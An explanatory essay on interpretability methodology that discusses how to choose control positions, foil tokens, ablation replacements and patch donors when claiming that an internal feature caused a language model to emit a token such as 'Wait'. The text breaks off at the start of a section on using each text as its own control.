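# Control conditions for claims about why a language model emitted a token

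## What a claim about one emitted token says

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by looking inside it. For language models, the networks behind chatbots, much of that research amounts to claims about single words. For example, a model stops partway through an arithmetic problem to write "Wait", or answers "yes" when asked whether a statement is true, and a researcher reports that some internal component explains why. The component might be a learned feature (a direction in the space of the network's internal states) or an attention head (a unit that carries information from one place in the text to another).

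A claim about why a model emitted a token always rests on a comparison, even when the comparison is unstated. It may be with other words the model could have written, other places in the text, or other ways of disturbing the network. The control condition is what the comparison is made against, and a poor one can create an apparent effect or hide a real one. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use records to work out why some people fell ill and others did not. They have worked on it for much longer, and both the vocabulary and several of the remedies come from them.

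### How a model emits a token

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the row of tokens the model computes a long list of numbers, the activation vector, and each layer of the network revises it. Attention lets a layer bring in information from earlier positions, never from later ones. After the top layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Writing ℓ(v) for the logit of token v, the probability of that token is

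p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), with the sum running over every token u.

A sampler then draws one token at random from these probabilities, the token joins the text, and the process starts again.

The emission position is the position whose probabilities the sampler draws from. If the text so far ends "so the answer is 12." and the next token is "Wait", the emission position is that of the full stop. "Wait" gets its own position only after it has been emitted, so activations there cannot explain why the model emitted it.

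A standard way to sample a token is to add an independent random number U(v), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to every logit ℓ(v) and emit the token with the largest sum ℓ(v) + U(v). This method, which *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses to generate variants of student essays, gives exactly the probabilities above. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) represents it as a causal graph with the noise as a separate outside variable, and in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) the emitted token is likewise a fixed function of the prompt, the model and the noise. The activations affect the token only through the logits. So if "Wait" had a probability of 0.30 and was drawn, nothing inside the model explains why this draw produced it when 70% of draws would not. A feature can at most explain why the probability was 0.30 rather than, say, 0.05.

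One could still ask whether, on this occasion, the model would have written something else without the feature. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes that question from the effect of an intervention, and answers it by inferring the noise behind the observed token and reusing it with the altered logits. The answer depends on the sampling method as well as the model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a change to the activations takes "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.18, "So" from 0.30 to 0.18, and everything else from 0.40 to 0.64. If the Gumbel noise is reused, 60% of the draws that gave "Wait" would give it again. Another sampler might pick one random number between 0 and 1 and look up which token's interval it falls in, with the intervals stacked in the order "So", "Wait", everything else. Reusing that number would repeat "Wait" only 20% of the time. Both samplers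 have the same token probabilities before and after the change, so the choice of sampler affects a claim about the single draw but not a claim about the probability.

### Three claims that sound alike

The individual numbers in an activation vector mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second, smaller network, rewrites each vector as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by an activity level that is usually zero. Each of these rarely active parts is called a latent. Ablation removes a latent by subtracting its activity times its direction from the vector, then runs the rest of the model on the result. Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded on another input, called the donor.

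A researcher who writes that a latent "explains" a "Wait" token could mean several things, each requiring a different comparison. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) illustrates the general point with coffee. Whether coffee raises blood pressure becomes a causal question only when someone specifies what coffee is being compared with. Comparing it with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of caffeine, while comparing it with water also includes the effects of every other compound in the cup.

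The weakest of the three claims, a claim of activity, is that the latent is active at the emission position. It needs to be checked against control positions, where the token did not follow. If a latent is active before 60% of all "Wait"s but also at 60% of positions everywhere, its activity is not specific to "Wait". Even a large difference can come from shallow cues, such as the presence of particular tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected latents that were much more active in written-out reasoning than in ordinary web text, which is the usual way to find a "reasoning feature". They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into the ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents became more active, though this counts shifts as small as a fifth of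 a standard deviation. They name "Wait" as one of the likely confounds.

A latent's activity also doesn't show what it does to the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separately measures which input tokens activate a latent and which output tokens it promotes, and these can differ. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), one latent activates strongly on tokens like "primary", but amplifying it heavily made the model repeat the word "school".

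A claim of effect is the stronger claim that removing the latent lowers the token's probability. Testing it requires running the same text without the removal, and also with a removal of similar size that lacks the claimed content (a sham intervention), since almost any damage changes some probabilities. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons on a large scale in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They deleted latents tied to one vocabulary item and recorded the fall in that item's logit, then did the same with random latents whose average activity was within a factor of two. Deleting the single-token latents lowered the logit significantly more in 178 of the 208 layers tested. This is good evidence that such latents promote their own token, but weaker evidence about emission, because Cho and colleagues measured the effect wherever the latent was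 active, and a latent tied to a word will often be active where the word has just appeared.

A claim about one emitted token also implies specificity, meaning that the latent acts on this token in particular. The comparison here is with another token the model could plausibly have emitted. Using the invented figures from the sampler example, suppose a latent adds about one unit to the logits of both "Wait" and "So". Ablating it lowers the probability of "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.18, and a paper could truthfully report that drop. But "Wait" and "So" are equally likely both before and after the ablation. The latent favours both openings over everything else and does not affect the choice between them.

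In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. They cut 620 of its texts just before the first "wait" and estimated, for each of 32,768 latents, how much the summed probability of the various spellings of "wait" would change if that latent were set to zero. They then studied the 50 latents with the largest positive scores and the 50 with the most negative. These scores bear directly on the claim about effect, and they are measured at the right position. The claim about activity stays open because every text in the average ends where "wait" follows, so there are no control positions. The claim about specificity also stays mostly open, because the score doesn't compare "wait" with any rival token and a latent that favours any fresh start could score highly. The best sign of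 specificity comes from a follow-up on a single prompt, in which amplifying several of the top latents produced strings of "wait wait wait".

Interpretability papers often seem to word claims more strongly than their evidence supports. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sorted 186 claims from 50 such papers by the strength of their evidence and of their wording, from association through intervention to statements about what would have happened in one particular case. Roughly half of the claims can be read as stronger than their evidence. Some may have been meant more weakly, since the coding depended on verbs such as "encodes", which some writers use loosely.

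### The vocabulary of cases and controls

Epidemiology has names for the parts of such a comparison, and they apply here with little change. The disease example in the table comes from *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* (Bashir, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), which discusses gum disease and its possible consequences.

| Term | In a study of disease | In a study of "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | a person | a position, together with the text before it |
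| Exposure | gum disease | the latent is active at the position |
| Outcome | diabetes | "Wait" comes next |
| Case | a person with diabetes | an emission position of "Wait" |
| Control | a person without it | a control position, where another token came next |
| Source population | the people from whom both groups come | the positions from which both groups come |
| Confounder | smoking | the position ends a sentence |

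*COSMOS-E* (Dekkers, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2019) defines confounding as a difference between groups in their risk of the outcome that comes from a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, not from the exposure itself. Smokers get more gum disease and more metabolic disease, so the two diseases would occur together to some degree even if neither affected the other.

Comparing activity before "Wait" with activity elsewhere is a case–control study. In medicine, such a study starts with people who are ill and people who are well and looks back at their exposures, whereas a cohort study starts with exposure and follows people forward to see who falls ill. The case–control design is efficient when the outcome is rare. *Real-world evidence for primary care*, a primer for clinicians, states that controls should show the pattern of exposure that the cases would have shown had they not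 developed the outcome, and random positions in a text rarely meet that requirement.

Defining the outcome takes as much care as choosing the controls. *Oops, Wait* (2026) splits the "wait"s in reasoning texts by whether they come before or after the probability of the answer jumps. The earlier ones tend to reopen or extend the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually", while the later ones tend to accompany checking and summing up. A study that pools them combines two outcomes, so it will underestimate the effect of a latent that contributes to only one of them.

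Interpretability researchers have one large advantage over epidemiologists, who learn only whether a person fell ill. Interpretability researchers can read the model's probability of "Wait" at every position, including those where the sampler drew another token, so they don't have to treat the outcome as a rare yes-or-no event.

### A latent that fires at full stops

In a constructed example, a researcher finds a latent that is active at 60% of the positions just before "Wait" and at 25% of random positions where other tokens follow. The odds of activity are 1.5 in the first group and 1/3 in the second, so they are 4.5 times as high before "Wait". The latent looks like a self-correction feature.

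Now the researcher sorts the positions by whether they end a sentence. The latent turns out to fire at 70% of sentence ends and at 20% of other positions, and it does so whether or not "Wait" follows. "Wait" usually opens a sentence, so 80% of the cases are sentence ends, against only 10% of the controls. For a thousand of each:

| Positions | Active among cases | Active among controls |
|---|---|---|
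| Sentence ends | 560 of 800 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Other positions | 40 of 200 (20%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| All | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

Within each row of like positions the difference is zero, so the whole 35-point gap comes from the mix of rows. A full stop both switches the latent on and makes "Wait" possible, and these data show no other connection between the latent and "Wait".

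With the same model and latent, the choice of controls can make the gap positive, zero or negative. If a share s of the controls are sentence ends, the latent is active at 20% + 50% × s of them. The gap shrinks to 15 points when half the controls are sentence ends, and it disappears at 80%. If the researcher had used only sentence ends, reasoning that "Wait" mostly comes there, the latent would have been active at 70% of the controls and would have seemed to suppress "Wait".

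Troitskii and colleagues describe a latent of roughly this kind, number 1565, that fires on full stops at the end of a stretch of reasoning. According to their ablation estimates, it lowers the probability of "wait". A raw count of how often it is active before "Wait" could easily have suggested the opposite.

The zero within each row does not prove that the latent has no effect, because another property might be offsetting a real effect. Sorting by sentence ends is valid here only because the full stop comes before the latent in the causal chain. Sorting by something the latent causes would remove a real effect from the comparison, a mistake called overmatching.

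### Does intervention make confounding irrelevant?

Someone who works with models every day may see no need to worry about confounders such as sentence ends. Epidemiologists worry about confounders because they cannot run the experiment. In medicine, each person shows only one potential outcome, since nobody can drink both the caffeinated and the decaffeinated cup on the same morning. Even a randomised trial only makes treatment independent of the patients' characteristics, so that the groups are alike on average. But a language model can run twice on the same text with the same weights, once with the latent and once without, and the two runs share every other characteristic. If the probability of "Wait" falls, the ablation caused the fall.

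The objection is right as far as it goes. If ablating a latent in a given text lowers the probability of "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.18, the edit caused that 12-point drop, and no property of the text can explain it away. But the researcher usually wants to say that a self-correction feature caused the "Wait", which is a much stronger claim than that the edit lowered its probability.

A confounder can enter when a researcher selects and names a latent. Suppose the full-stop latent actually helps the model start new sentences. The researcher selects it for the gap of 60% against 25%, calls it a self-correction feature, ablates it, and sees "Wait" fall. "So" and "But" also fall, but the researcher doesn't check them. Even though the ablation is exact, the researcher's conclusion is wrong because the selection was confounded. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) documents a similar case in studies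 of attention heads supposed to carry social bias. These studies used a judge's label of "fair" or "unfair" both to pick the heads and to score the intervention, but within any one prompt that label was correlated with response length and the presence of a word for a protected group. Using separate data for picking and scoring does not help, because the same label defines both. The paper instead proposes changing the comparison itself, for instance by holding the prompt constant or comparing responses of similar length.

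Searching more latents also produces more false positives. If each useless latent has a 1% chance of passing a threshold, about 330 of 32,768 will pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that standard methods, including causal ones, can return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests reduces false positives due to chance, but it doesn't rule out effects that are well above chance yet no larger than in a random network.

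An edit can also change more than the property it is named for. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that swapping single coordinates between natural activations will, with enough swaps, produce activations outside the natural range. For example, suppose natural activations lie inside a circle of radius 1 and include the points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Replacing the first point's second coordinate with that of the other gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, at distance 1.27 from the centre. The model may never reach such a state on real text, so the token may change for reasons that don't apply in ordinary use.

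To test how misleading a successful intervention can be, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could activate under an intervention. One popular method trains a direction in activation space so that swapping values along it changes the answer. On a pronoun task, with the more visible kinds of pathway in place, 81% to 100% of that method's successes worked mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range, which is reassuring for plain patching in those models. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, a restricted form of the trained method, applied at the final token, depended on abnormal activity in about 30% of its successes on a grammar task. Checking individual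 units also misses pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions a causal claim needs, including the one at issue here, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel route. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for thirty more, but the coders for those papers worked from titles, abstracts and similar details, so that result is weak evidence about the full texts.

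Last, the result applies only to the text it came from. Joshi and colleagues allow an intervention to support a statement only about the conditions tested. This limit can matter even between two similar prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found a circuit, meaning a set of components that together produce a behaviour, on one sentence and used it for patching on another. The difference in probability between the two candidate answers went from 0.12 to −0.22, reversing which answer the model favoured in the second sentence.

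The choice of autoencoder limits the result in the same way. Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of latents that represented the same token in the same model but came from autoencoders with different training recipes. Deleting the latent from one recipe disturbed later layers more than deleting its counterpart. When they deleted latents from a third recipe, on two other models, the token returned to within twice its former rank at the same layer 96% to 98% of the time, apparently because other latents compensated for the missing one. A researcher who had only the third recipe's latents might conclude that they hardly matter.

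## Two counterfactuals: the token not emitted and the activation put in its place

To explain why a model wrote "Wait", a researcher has to choose another token it could have written instead and another value the latent or head under study could have had. Changing either choice can reverse the finding.

### The token the model did not write

The idea of naming an alternative comes from research on how people explain things. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces it to Hilton (1988) and Lipton (1990), and gives the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. The unchosen alternative is called the foil. According to *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), stating the foil makes explaining easier because many factors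 can be left out, and readers who aren't given a foil tend to assume one, possibly the wrong one. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) applied the idea to next-token prediction, where the foil is another token.

For an emitted token a and an alternative token b, the usual score is the logit difference:

D = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) = log( p(a) / p(b) ).

The two expressions are equal because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. The effect of an ablation is the change in D.

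The main alternatives to this score are the probability of the emitted token, the logarithm of that probability, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved. The KL divergence is the sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) ), where p is the distribution before the ablation and q the one after. The table below uses constructed numbers to compare these measures on three ablations that all lower the probability of "Wait" from 0.30 to 0.18. Ablation A, from the sampler example, lowers the logits of "Wait" and "So" by about one unit each.

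| | Before | Ablation A | Ablation B | Ablation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Wait" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Probability of "So" | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Everything else | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Change in log-probability of "Wait" | | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Change in logit difference | | 0 | −0.85 | −0.67 |
| KL divergence | | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Probability and log-probability don't distinguish A, B and C. The logit difference shows that A doesn't change the choice between "Wait" and "So", B moves probability from "Wait" to "So", and C lowers "Wait" relative to every other token. KL divergence correctly ranks A as the largest disturbance but doesn't show which tokens' probabilities changed. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the score among the five things that a claim about a model's output must specify,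 because two explanations of the same token can use different scores.

The raw logit of "Wait" is a worse score than any of these. Ablation A could lower two logits by one unit or raise all the others by one unit. The probabilities would be the same either way, but the raw logit of "Wait" would fall only in the first case. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, so a method that divides up the raw logit mostly explains an arbitrary offset.

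Probability has two further problems. The effect of a given logit change on it depends heavily on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.76, but from 0.001 only to 0.007. And because probability can't go below zero, it can hide components that work against a token. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) showed this on indirect object identification, a standard test in which GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that make the correct name less likely. In one set-up the correct name started at a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most three percentage points, barely enough to count as a detection. Measuring probability missed one of the two heads there, and missed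 both in a set-up where the starting probability was 0.0005. Measuring the logit difference found both heads each time. A search for a latent that suppresses "Wait" has the same problem at every position where "Wait" was already unlikely.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises whether the emitted token's logit goes up or the alternative's goes down. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that when a run starts with high probability on the wrong answer, crude damage that flattens the whole distribution lowers that probability and so looks like an improvement. They trust the logit difference most when scores disagree, but recommend checking each token's log-probability as well. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, pair the logit difference with KL divergence,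 so that an intervention has to move the two answers while disturbing the other tokens as little as possible. Reporting all of these measures takes almost no extra computation, since they come from the same run of the model.

### Choosing the alternative

The choice of alternative token determines which effects cancel in the comparison. Suppose that one latent adds 2 to the logit of every token that can open a sentence, and another adds 1 to tokens that express doubt, such as "Wait" and "But". Ablating the first latent lowers the logit of "Wait" by 2 relative to a mid-sentence word like "of", but does not change it relative to "So" or "But". Ablating the second lowers it by 1 relative to "of" and "So", but does not change it relative to "But". All of these results are correct, but a researcher who wants to know why the model expressed doubt should use "So". Comparing only with "of" would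 mostly explain why the model began a sentence.

The alternative should usually have the same grammatical role as the emitted token. Zhang and Nanda point out that when one name is compared with another, a head that boosts all names equally doesn't affect the score.

The alternative word should also have the same number of tokens as the emitted word, preferably one. If the alternative takes two tokens, only its first token can be compared at the emission position, and that token may also begin several other words. Stoehr and colleagues chose tasks in which both candidate answers are single tokens. If a word has several single-token spellings, with and without a capital or a leading space, their probabilities can be added before taking the logarithm, as long as the same is done for the alternative.

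The alternative should also be plausible in context, and the researcher should fix it before intervening. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares a reference answer with its strongest rival in the undisturbed run and keeps the same rival after the intervention. Suppose "Wait", "So" and "But" have logits of 5.0, 4.8 and 4.7, and an ablation lowers "So" to 3.8. The lead of "Wait" over "So" grows from 0.2 to 1.2. If the researcher switches to "But", now the strongest rival, the lead grows only from 0.2 to 0.3 and most of the effect disappears.

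Good alternative tokens are hard to find in realistic text. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers on four benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and tasks for AI agents. In each answer, they looked for the earliest token at which the model went wrong and the highest-ranked alternative that would correct its course. They also required a logit difference above 1, or odds of at least 2.7 to 1, partly because running a model at lower numerical precision can shift the difference by about 0.5. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a usable pair. Conclusions from these pairs therefore apply to a minority of the errors, probably the more clear-cut ones.

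That threshold would also be a poor fit for most studies of "Wait". Tan and colleagues had the model always emit its top token, but in sampled text "Wait" can appear when "So" was equally or more likely. Discarding small differences would remove the near-ties, so it seems better to keep them and report results for two or three alternatives.

### What goes in the activation's place

Removing a component always means giving it some other value. The common choices differ in what they leave behind.

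| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | whether the output depends on anything the component adds, including what it adds to every text |
| Mean | its average over a reference set of texts | whether the output depends on how this activation differs from that average |
| Position-specific mean | its average at the same position across those texts | the same, with whatever is typical of the position left in place |
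| Resampled | its value on another text drawn at random | whether this text's value matters, compared with another natural value |
| Counterfactual | its value on a chosen donor text | whether the property that differs between the two texts matters |
| Optimal | the constant that disturbs the outputs least on average | how much the model loses when the component carries no information about the text |

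The names vary across papers, so readers have to check what was copied. Heimersheim and Nanda, for instance, use "resample ablation" for patching from a chosen donor.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state inside the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If a head adds between 9 and 11 units in some direction on every text, zero ablation takes away about 10 and mean ablation at most 1. Later layers may rely on the constant 10 even though it carries no information about the text. The problem should be milder for a latent, since it is inactive most of the time and zero is its usual value.

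Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways a replacement does harm. It deletes information about the text, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. They therefore search for the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the originals. No other replacement chosen without looking at the text can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't do less average damage than the best constant in the mixture. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must then come from the value that was put in.

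The replacement activation can cause much of the damage measured in an ablation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. If that is typical, most of the damage measured in a zero ablation comes from the zeros. Optimal ablation of the median component did 89% as much damage as patching from a carefully built donor, and its ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from patching.

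### The same head under zero and mean ablation

One small experiment shows how much the choice can matter for a single latent. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The test texts had the form A B … A, and a model that detects the repetition should predict B next. This is called induction. One latent was much more active on these texts than on matched controls, and the snippets of ordinary text that activated it most, such as "Never stop. Never break.", also contained repeated words.

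To find out what drives this latent, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time:

| Head | Change in the latent under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

In the zero-ablation column, ablating head 3 lowers the induction latent, but in the mean-ablation column, ablating any single head doesn't lower it. The zero-ablation result seemed to show clearly that head 3 drives the latent, and the researcher had partly written it up as a discovery. The two methods don't always conflict. Ablating head 6 lowered a second latent, which responds to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both.

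These results cover one model and one layer. The overall pattern held across three training runs of the autoencoder, but the percentages come from a single run, and nobody tried resampling. The mean result also doesn't fully rule out a contribution from head 3, because the average came from the induction texts themselves. If head 3 writes the same "this word is a repeat" signal at the end of every induction text, an average taken at that position will contain the signal and put it back. An average over the matched controls would remove the signal.

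A study of "Wait" could easily make this mistake. If the reference set contains only positions where the model emits "Wait", the mean keeps whatever those positions share, including any signal that promotes "Wait". Optimal ablation would be worse, because the constant that best preserves the outputs would itself promote "Wait". The reference set therefore has to include control positions.

In other experiments, the choice of replacement value hardly affected the conclusion. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Performance on school mathematics problems fell by 41% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and 36% when means did, compared with 6% for five random heads. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the neurons most important for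 language tasks reduced accuracy on those tasks by 8.5 points with zeros, 6.2 with means and 19.6 with counterfactual values. These drops differ considerably, but accuracy on other kinds of task fell by less than one point with each method, so all three support the conclusion that the neurons are specialised for language tasks.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests when zero and mean ablation will give similar results. For five of seven model families, the performance drops under the two methods were correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.77 for Gemma and 0.54 for GPT-2. In the five families, average activations were close to zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same value, whereas GPT-2's averages often differed from zero. A researcher can compute a component's mean in advance to check whether it is close to zero.

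Resampling can also produce a result that the other methods don't. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found on one band of inputs worked slightly better on that band than on others. This advantage was significant in every model under resampling and in none under position-specific mean ablation. Under zero ablation, it was at most 0.012 in accuracy. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than real specialisation. That may be right, but zero ablation reduced the larger models' accuracy to nearly zero, which left little room for any difference.

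### Lining up the donor with the recipient

The standard advice on patching dates from 2023 and 2024. Before then, researchers often added random noise to the embeddings (the input vectors) of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping those words for similar ones of the same token length, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise gave peak effects two to five times as high as swaps did. Noise also seemed to disrupt the mechanism under study. On the name task in GPT-2 small, attention heads that normally put 58% of their attention on the right name split it 26% to 21% between the two names when noise was added. Zhang and Nanda recommended swaps, and Heimersheim and Nanda later recommended patching over ablation in most situations, because the donor determines what varies. For the text "The Colosseum is in", a donor about the Louvre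 varies the landmark, and an Italian translation varies the language.

That advice assumed short templates, for which a matching donor is easy to write. Li and Janson observe that the method requires two texts that share all but a few tokens, and that such a pair may be impossible to construct for some behaviours. Much of the later work deals with texts that don't line up.

Patching copies an activation from one position to another, so the two positions must have the same role in their texts. Equal length doesn't guarantee this. "In Rome the old bridge fell" and "The old bridge in Rome fell" both have six words. If each word is one token, patching the second position writes the activation for "old" over the one for "Rome". Differences in length can also cancel. If the donor's name is one token longer and its last clause is one token shorter, the total lengths match, but everything between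 the name and that clause is off by one. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which compares real drug names with partly or wholly invented ones, therefore keeps only sets in which both the names and the full prompts have equal token counts.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches activations between prompts of different lengths. It matches section headings across the two prompts and maps the positions between headings proportionally, so the middle of a ten-token section maps to the middle of a fourteen-token one. Each activation lands in the right section, but not necessarily on the right word. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) instead copies each activation to the same index, which suits pairs that share a prompt and differ only in the answer.

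Misplacing a patch by one token can change what information it transfers. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares a model's activations on "The capital of Japan is" and "The currency of Japan is" by translating the difference between them into vocabulary. At "Japan", the model predicts "is" for both texts, and the difference reflects the relation, contrasting place words with money words. One token later, at "is", the difference contains candidate answers, such as "Tokyo" and "yen". A patch at "Japan" would therefore mostly transfer the kind of question, while a patch at "is" would mostly transfer the answer.

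*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides some direct evidence on alignment. Cheng and Zhang gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model five worked examples of a simple task, such as putting words in capitals, and replaced the activations on those examples with ones from another task. For their best pair of tasks, the model switched to the other task in 95% of trials. When they shuffled the same activations among positions, the rate fell to 55%. Their findings on token counts are harder to use, because the main text calls matching counts critical but an appendix reports 90% transfer for a pair whose average counts differ. The appendix also reports 0% to 10% transfer for two pairs whose counts match, so matching counts clearly doesn't ensure that a patch works.

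For free-running text like a chain of reasoning, the simplest donor is probably the same text with one token changed shortly before the emission position, such as "12" to "13". All the other tokens then line up.

### How strong the intervention is

Two patches can differ in size as well as in content, and a larger one will often move the output more. Stoehr and colleagues make the size explicit by multiplying an activation by 1 + βα, where α is a learned number for each place in the model and β is set by the experimenter. At β = 0 nothing changes, and a negative β reverses the intervention. Plotting the logit difference against β shows whether the effect grows steadily or appears only at extreme values, which a single setting can't show.

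A researcher comparing two interventions must decide what to hold equal. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, used sentence pairs in which a singular or plural subject calls for "is" or "are". They built one patch from a fixed group of latents and a second from the same latents, with activity levels recalculated by another method. They then rescaled the second patch to match the first in either vector length or the KL divergence it caused.

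On 304 new inputs to a Llama model, the original patch made the donor's answer win 175 times. The second patch lost 11 of those wins and gained one elsewhere when matched on length, and reproduced every outcome when matched on KL divergence. This doesn't make KL divergence the right standard, because it includes the two answer tokens, so matching on it partly matches the effect being compared. It also requires running the model on the test input first. Zhang and colleagues treat the KL version as a diagnostic. On 24 sentences about gender agreement, matching the length separately at each position came closest to the original patch. A comparison of two latents should at least state which measure of strength was matched. Dividing the effect by the size of the perturbation becomes important when activations grow or shrink along a text.

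### When patching one position does nothing

A patch at one position often leaves the output unchanged, but the activation there may still matter. In Cheng and Zhang's main experiment, a simple classifier could identify the task from the activation at the last token of the worked examples with 100% accuracy in most layers. But replacing that activation with one from another task never switched the task, in any of the 28 layers. Replacing the activations on all the example tokens at once, at layer 8, switched it in 96% of trials for the best pair of tasks. For three pairs that transferred well, replacing ten of the roughly nineteen output tokens gave 10% transfer, and replacing all of them gave 90%. Most other pairs hardly transferred even when all of them were replaced, and the average across all 56 pairs was 17%.

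Redundancy produces this pattern, and whether a researcher notices it depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two components that feed a third. If either is enough, spoiling one does nothing because the other is still enough, but restoring one in a spoiled run brings the behaviour back. If both are needed, spoiling either one has an effect and restoring only one has none. Cheng and Zhang's first query token, the start of the new problem, looks like the second case. In the first half of the network, adding noise at that token broke the task in 53% to 100% of trials, but a transplant there never switched the task. Some heads also become active only when another fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

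A null result can also come from the choice of donor. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that runs patching experiments. Their instructions to the agent say that a null result can mean either that the component has no influence on the token or that the donor and the recipient carry the same information about it. They tell the agent to try several donors that differ in different ways. Some null results are certain in advance if the model lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In such a model, two texts that are identical up to a certain token also have identical activations up to that token, so patching any of those activations changes nothing.

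A null result limits the size of one effect, that of patching from this donor at this layer and position with everything else unchanged. Cheng and Zhang found no switches in 50 trials at layer 14, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. They counted only complete switches to the donor's task, so a patch that moved the logits halfway would score zero, though measuring the logit difference would reveal it. A null is much more convincing alongside a positive control, such as a patch over more positions that does change the token in the same texts, because the control shows that the donor, the alignment and the score could detect an effect.

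## Choosing control positions within the same text

Patching and ablation show what an activation does at the emission position. They don't show whether a latent is more active there than elsewhere, which requires a comparison with control positions. The same text is the obvious source of these, because all its positions share a prompt, topic and writing style.

Those shared properties are related to how often a model writes "Wait". *Oops, Wait* measured how likely a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was, on average, to start a paragraph of its reasoning with "Wait". The probability was 15% in texts that reached the right answer and 26% in texts that didn't. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller DeepSeek model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt hinted at an answer. A latent that only tracks how hard the problem is would therefore look more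 active in texts with many "Wait"s. Comparing positions within one text avoids this confound, as long as the difficulty stays the same throughout.

### Each text as its own control

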